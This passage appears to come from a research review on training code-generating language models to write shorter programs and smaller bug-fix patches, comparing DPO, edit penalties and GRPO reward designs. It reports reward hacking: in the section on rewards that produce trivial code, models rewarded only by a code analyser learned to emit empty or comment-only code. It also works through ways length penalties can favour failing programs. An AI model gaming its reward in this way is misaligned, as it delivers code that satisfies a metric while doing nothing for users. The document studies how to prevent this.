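The DPO experiments by Gee and colleagues, which rewarded speed and correctness, shortened code without targeting length. Across the four models, the better versions cut length by 10–20% on average. Pass rates also rose, whether the models had 1, 10 or 100 attempts at each problem. Code can therefore become both shorter and more correct, at least on short Python tasks.

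In *ShortCoder*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 828 pairs of original and simplified programs. They based the pairs on ten rules for writing the same logic more compactly, such as replacing a loop that builds a list with a one-line expression. They report 18.1% fewer tokens with no loss of performance.

None of the ten rules removes comments, unnecessary checks or unused helper functions, so the method does more to compact syntax than to reduce code bloat. Even compacting syntax can change what the code does. One rule merges assignments, so that `a = 1` and `b = 1` become `a = b = 1`. This is safe for numbers, but if both variables start as empty lists, the merged version gives them the same list, and adding an item to one also adds it to the other.

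Liu and colleagues also mention that cutting code length by more than 30% coincided with an 18.7% drop in pass rates for a DeepSeek model. They give no source where they cite the figure, so it is a reason for caution but not firm evidence of a threshold.

### Training for smaller patches

When a model changes existing code, the size of the patch can matter more than the length of the program, because a reviewer has to read the patch. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) measured how much code models change unnecessarily when they fix a bug. They made one or two small changes to each of 400 working Python functions, causing its tests to fail. Undoing those changes gives a known minimal fix.

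One bug needed a one-line correction. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input validation and code to handle missing values. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

The study's main measure, excess edit distance, is roughly the share of the function's tokens that the model changed, minus the share that the minimal fix changes. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of patches that passed the tests. When a majority found one patch easier to review, that patch had the smaller excess edit distance 94.8% of the time.

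Simply asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the pass rate by 2.3 points. To try to make this behavior permanent, Zhu and colleagues then trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 4,141 broken programs. They tested it on kinds of bugs that were not in its training data and used the LiveCodeBench benchmark to measure how well it could still write new programs.

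| Training method | Pass@1 on new kinds of bug | Excess edit distance | Change on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on minimal fixes | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own smallest repairs | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| DPO, smallest repair over largest | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning with an edit penalty | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

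The model fine-tuned on minimal fixes learned to undo familiar bugs, passing 93.2% of the time, but did badly on new ones. Of the three methods that still worked, reinforcement learning made the smallest patches, and it was the only one that did not damage general coding ability. Rewarding correctness alone gave a pass rate of 73.5% and an excess of 0.189, and adding the edit penalty improved both.

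The test favours small edits, because a bug made by changing one or two details usually needs only a small repair. On real Java bugs, the trained model changed 35 tokens per repair, down from 52, and its pass rate fell from 7.4% to 7.0%. A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with its pass rate falling from 14.9% to 14.5%. Both models fixed so few of these bugs that a modest loss of ability would be hard to detect.

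Fine-tuning may work better with different training data. *PAFT* (2026) fine-tuned models on pairs of buggy and fixed programs and reported higher pass rates and smaller edits than AdaPatcher, an earlier method that combined fine-tuning with DPO.

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, found that rewarding models only for repairs that pass tests can enlarge their patches. When they trained models this way with GRPO, the pass rate rose, but the edits also grew, eventually exceeding 0.6 changed lines for every line of the buggy program. This training used no learned reward model, so a reward model's length bias can't explain the growth.

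The researchers then added a penalty for large edits. The table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter model on Python and Verilog, a language for designing chips. A repair is precise if it passes the tests and changes no more lines than the reference fix.

| Training | Python, pass@1 | Python, precise repairs | Verilog, pass@1 | Verilog, precise repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
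| Tests only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Tests and edit penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

The penalty did not lower pass@1 here, but with it a smaller model fixed fewer bugs when allowed several attempts. Given ten attempts at each Python bug, the three-billion-parameter model fixed 86.5% before training, 88.4% after training on tests only, and 81.1% after training with the edit penalty. The penalty may have made the model's attempts more alike.

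A smaller patch doesn't always mean a shorter program. An edit penalty counts deletions as well as additions, so it discourages a model both from adding bloat and from removing existing bloat.

| Experiment | Change in length | Change in pass rate | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, fine-tuning then DPO | 93–100% of passing programs shorter than the APPS solution, up from 20–67% | Pass@1 not reported; Pass@5 rose for two models | Amount of code saved |
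| Gee and colleagues, DPO | Up to 48% shorter on MBPP, 23% on HumanEval | Pass@1 rose | Readability |
| Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning | 18.1% fewer tokens | Reported as maintained | Rules don't cover comments, checks or helpers |
| Zhu and colleagues, edit penalty compared with tests only | Excess edits from 0.189 to 0.050 | Pass@1 from 73.5% to 78.2% | Comments, which the measure ignores |
| Ke and colleagues, edit penalty compared with tests only (7B, Python) | Precise repairs from 47.4% to 81.6% | Pass@1 from 89.8% to 91.2% | Length of the whole program |

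### How a penalty can reward failure

Suppose a program earns 1 point for passing its tests and loses 0.02 points per line whether or not it passes. A correct 60-line program scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. A failing five-line program scores −0.1, so training would favour it over the correct one. An empty file would score 0, higher than either.

A safer design rewards only programs that pass and uses a smaller penalty for length. At 0.005 points per line, a correct 20-line program scores 0.9, a correct 60-line program scores 0.7 and every failing program scores 0. A correct program scores higher than a failing one unless it reaches 200 lines, and capping the penalty would remove that exception.

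The choice of training algorithm still matters, because GRPO divides each program's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. If all the programs in a group are correct, but half have 20 lines and half have 60, the average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the short programs get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. Training then discourages a correct 60-line program as strongly as it would discourage a failing program in a group where half pass. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the advantages would be only +0.1 and −0.1.

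Zhu and colleagues deliberately score some correct repairs below failed ones. A failing repair scores −0.2, and a passing one scores 0.1 minus its excess edit distance, so a passing repair with an excess of 0.4 scores −0.3. This scoring did not lower the pass rate in their experiment, probably because small fixes were nearly always available.

The penalty applies only to changes beyond those in the reference fix, so it does not penalize a large repair when the bug requires one. But it can penalize a different, equally valid solution. In a review of 100 passing repairs with many changes beyond the reference fix, about 18% of those with a clear verdict were valid alternatives rather than fixes with unnecessary edits.

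Ke and colleagues gave every failing repair 0 and every correct repair 1 minus a limited penalty:

reward for a correct repair = 1 − β · σ(standardised edit size)

The standardised edit size compares a repair with the other correct repairs in its group, so the formula needs no reference fix. The function σ keeps the penalty between 0 and β, so any correct repair scores higher than any failing one as long as β is below 1. The penalty applies only when enough of the group's repairs pass, which lets the model learn to fix a bug before it learns to keep the edit small.

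### Rewards that produce trivial code

Removing the reward for correctness can be worse than setting a penalty too high. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, rewarded programs in which an automatic analyser found no security or maintenance problems. In early experiments without a correctness reward, the model learned to write empty code or only comments, which contain nothing for the analyser to flag.

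They later compared this reward with one that averaged the analyser's result and the share of tests passed. The table shows the results on APPS+, a set of coding problems. For these problems, the analyser checks the code for faults such as missing type information.

| Model size | Reward | Passes the tests | Passes the analyser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Before training | 19.7% | 21.8% |
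| 0.5 billion | Analyser only | 4.4% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 billion | Analyser and tests | 30.6% | 95.6% |
| 7 billion | Before training | 59.0% | 15.8% |
| 7 billion | Analyser only | 56.5% | 94.4% |
| 7 billion | Analyser and tests | 66.7% | 92.3% |

The collapse was severe only for the smallest model. The larger model learned to satisfy the analyser while still solving most of the problems it had solved before, and its pass rate on one set of security tasks rose under the analyser-only reward. Training with a reward that trivial code can fully satisfy does not always produce trivial code, but the reward does little to prevent it.

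Averaging the two scores does not entirely remove the incentive. A function that does nothing could earn 0.5 by satisfying the analyser, as much as a program that passes every test but lacks one type annotation. Averaging worked in these experiments, where a program that passed every test and satisfied the analyser could earn 1.

In the systematic review, Kadam likewise found that some policies trained on a single quality signal produced empty, trivial or very short code. The reinforcement learning methods that avoided this also rewarded correctness. A reward for brevity alone would have the same weakness, since the shortest possible program is an empty one.

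In Kadam's own experiments, a combined reward for passing tests and satisfying analysers did not collapse, but one of the two Gemma models' pass rates on HumanEval+ fell by at least 7.7 points. The other's changed little. No comparable loss appeared on newer problems, so the drop may be specific to HumanEval+.

Another safeguard is a minimum length. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) subtracts 3 points when an output has fewer than 100 tokens and its length differs from the reference's by more than 25. The accuracy score is at most 1, so a very short answer can't score well unless the reference is also short. The penalty requires a reference for every task, and a model could still reach the minimum by padding its output.

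### What a shorter program can lose

Passing tests does not mean that nothing useful has gone. The eight-line program that totals each customer's orders can be cut to six:

```python
import csv
from collections import defaultdict
def totals(p):
    s = defaultdict(float)
    for r in csv.DictReader(open(p)): s[r["customer"]] += float(r["amount"])
    return s
```

This version returns the same totals for ordinary files, but it shortens the names `path`, `spent` and `row` to single letters and no longer explicitly closes the file. It also omits `newline=""`, which Python's CSV reader needs to handle line breaks inside quoted text correctly. A test without such line breaks would not reveal the difference.

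The unit of length affects what a model has an incentive to cut. A penalty per line encourages squeezing a loop onto one line, while a penalty per character encourages short names. Zhu and colleagues avoid rewarding shorter names by counting each name as one unit. They also remove comments before measuring length, so the penalty neither encourages deleting useful comments nor discourages useless ones.

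**Checks** are harder to protect. Under the safer penalty of 0.005 per line, suppose a 20-line program passes 90% of the time and an extra check would raise that to 92%. The expected reward is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 without the check. A two-line check raises it to 0.92 × 0.89 = 0.819, but a five-line check lowers it to 0.92 × 0.875 = 0.805, so the model earns more by leaving the longer check out. A check that the tests never trigger always lowers the reward, even if it would prevent a failure in real use.

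Such checks are a large part of what an edit penalty discourages. Zhu and colleagues found that 64% of 530 passing repairs with a large excess added broad validation, other checks or fallbacks. These additions are usually unwelcome in a local bug fix, but some might be necessary in a new program that must handle unreliable data.

An alternative is to penalise redundancy instead of length, as *MIST-RL* (2026) does for a model that writes unit tests. A valid test that adds nothing new loses points, and the penalty grows with the number of tests already written, but a useful test earns points even late in the sequence. A similar reward for ordinary programs could delete each part in turn and penalise those whose removal doesn't change the test results. But it would need thorough tests, because a check for a case that the tests miss would look redundant.

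### Shorter reasoning is a separate goal

Shorter reasoning does not guarantee a shorter program, and it can affect whether the program works. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) gave six models 100 Python tasks, 14 of them from a hard set, and asked them to give their reasoning in numbered steps. For each task a model solved, they then reduced the number of steps until the model failed.

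On the standard tasks, programs often stayed correct after cuts of about 10–30%. Gemini 2.5 Flash tolerated cuts best, while o3-mini mostly tolerated only 10–20%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ began to fail at smaller cuts. On the hard tasks, most models failed after a cut of 10%. But each model had solved only two to five of those tasks before any cuts, so the results are weak evidence about hard problems in general.

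The cuts were also coarse because the models averaged about six steps per task, so a 10% cut is less than one step and a 30% cut is about two. A model could fit the same reasoning into fewer, longer steps, which would save little.

Larger cuts sometimes removed something essential. In one task, the program had to read a JSON file, write the result to a new file and return that file's location. When Xue and colleagues cut the reasoning from seven steps to four, it no longer covered reading or writing the files, and the program failed.

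The experiment supports modest cuts to reasoning on ordinary tasks, but it can't show whether those cuts also reduce code bloat, because it measured only whether the programs worked. They might, since Sonar found that GPT-5 wrote less code at lower reasoning effort, though the programs also passed less often at the lowest setting. To tell whether less reasoning removes bloat or necessary code, researchers would need to compare the length of passing programs for the same tasks before and after the cut.
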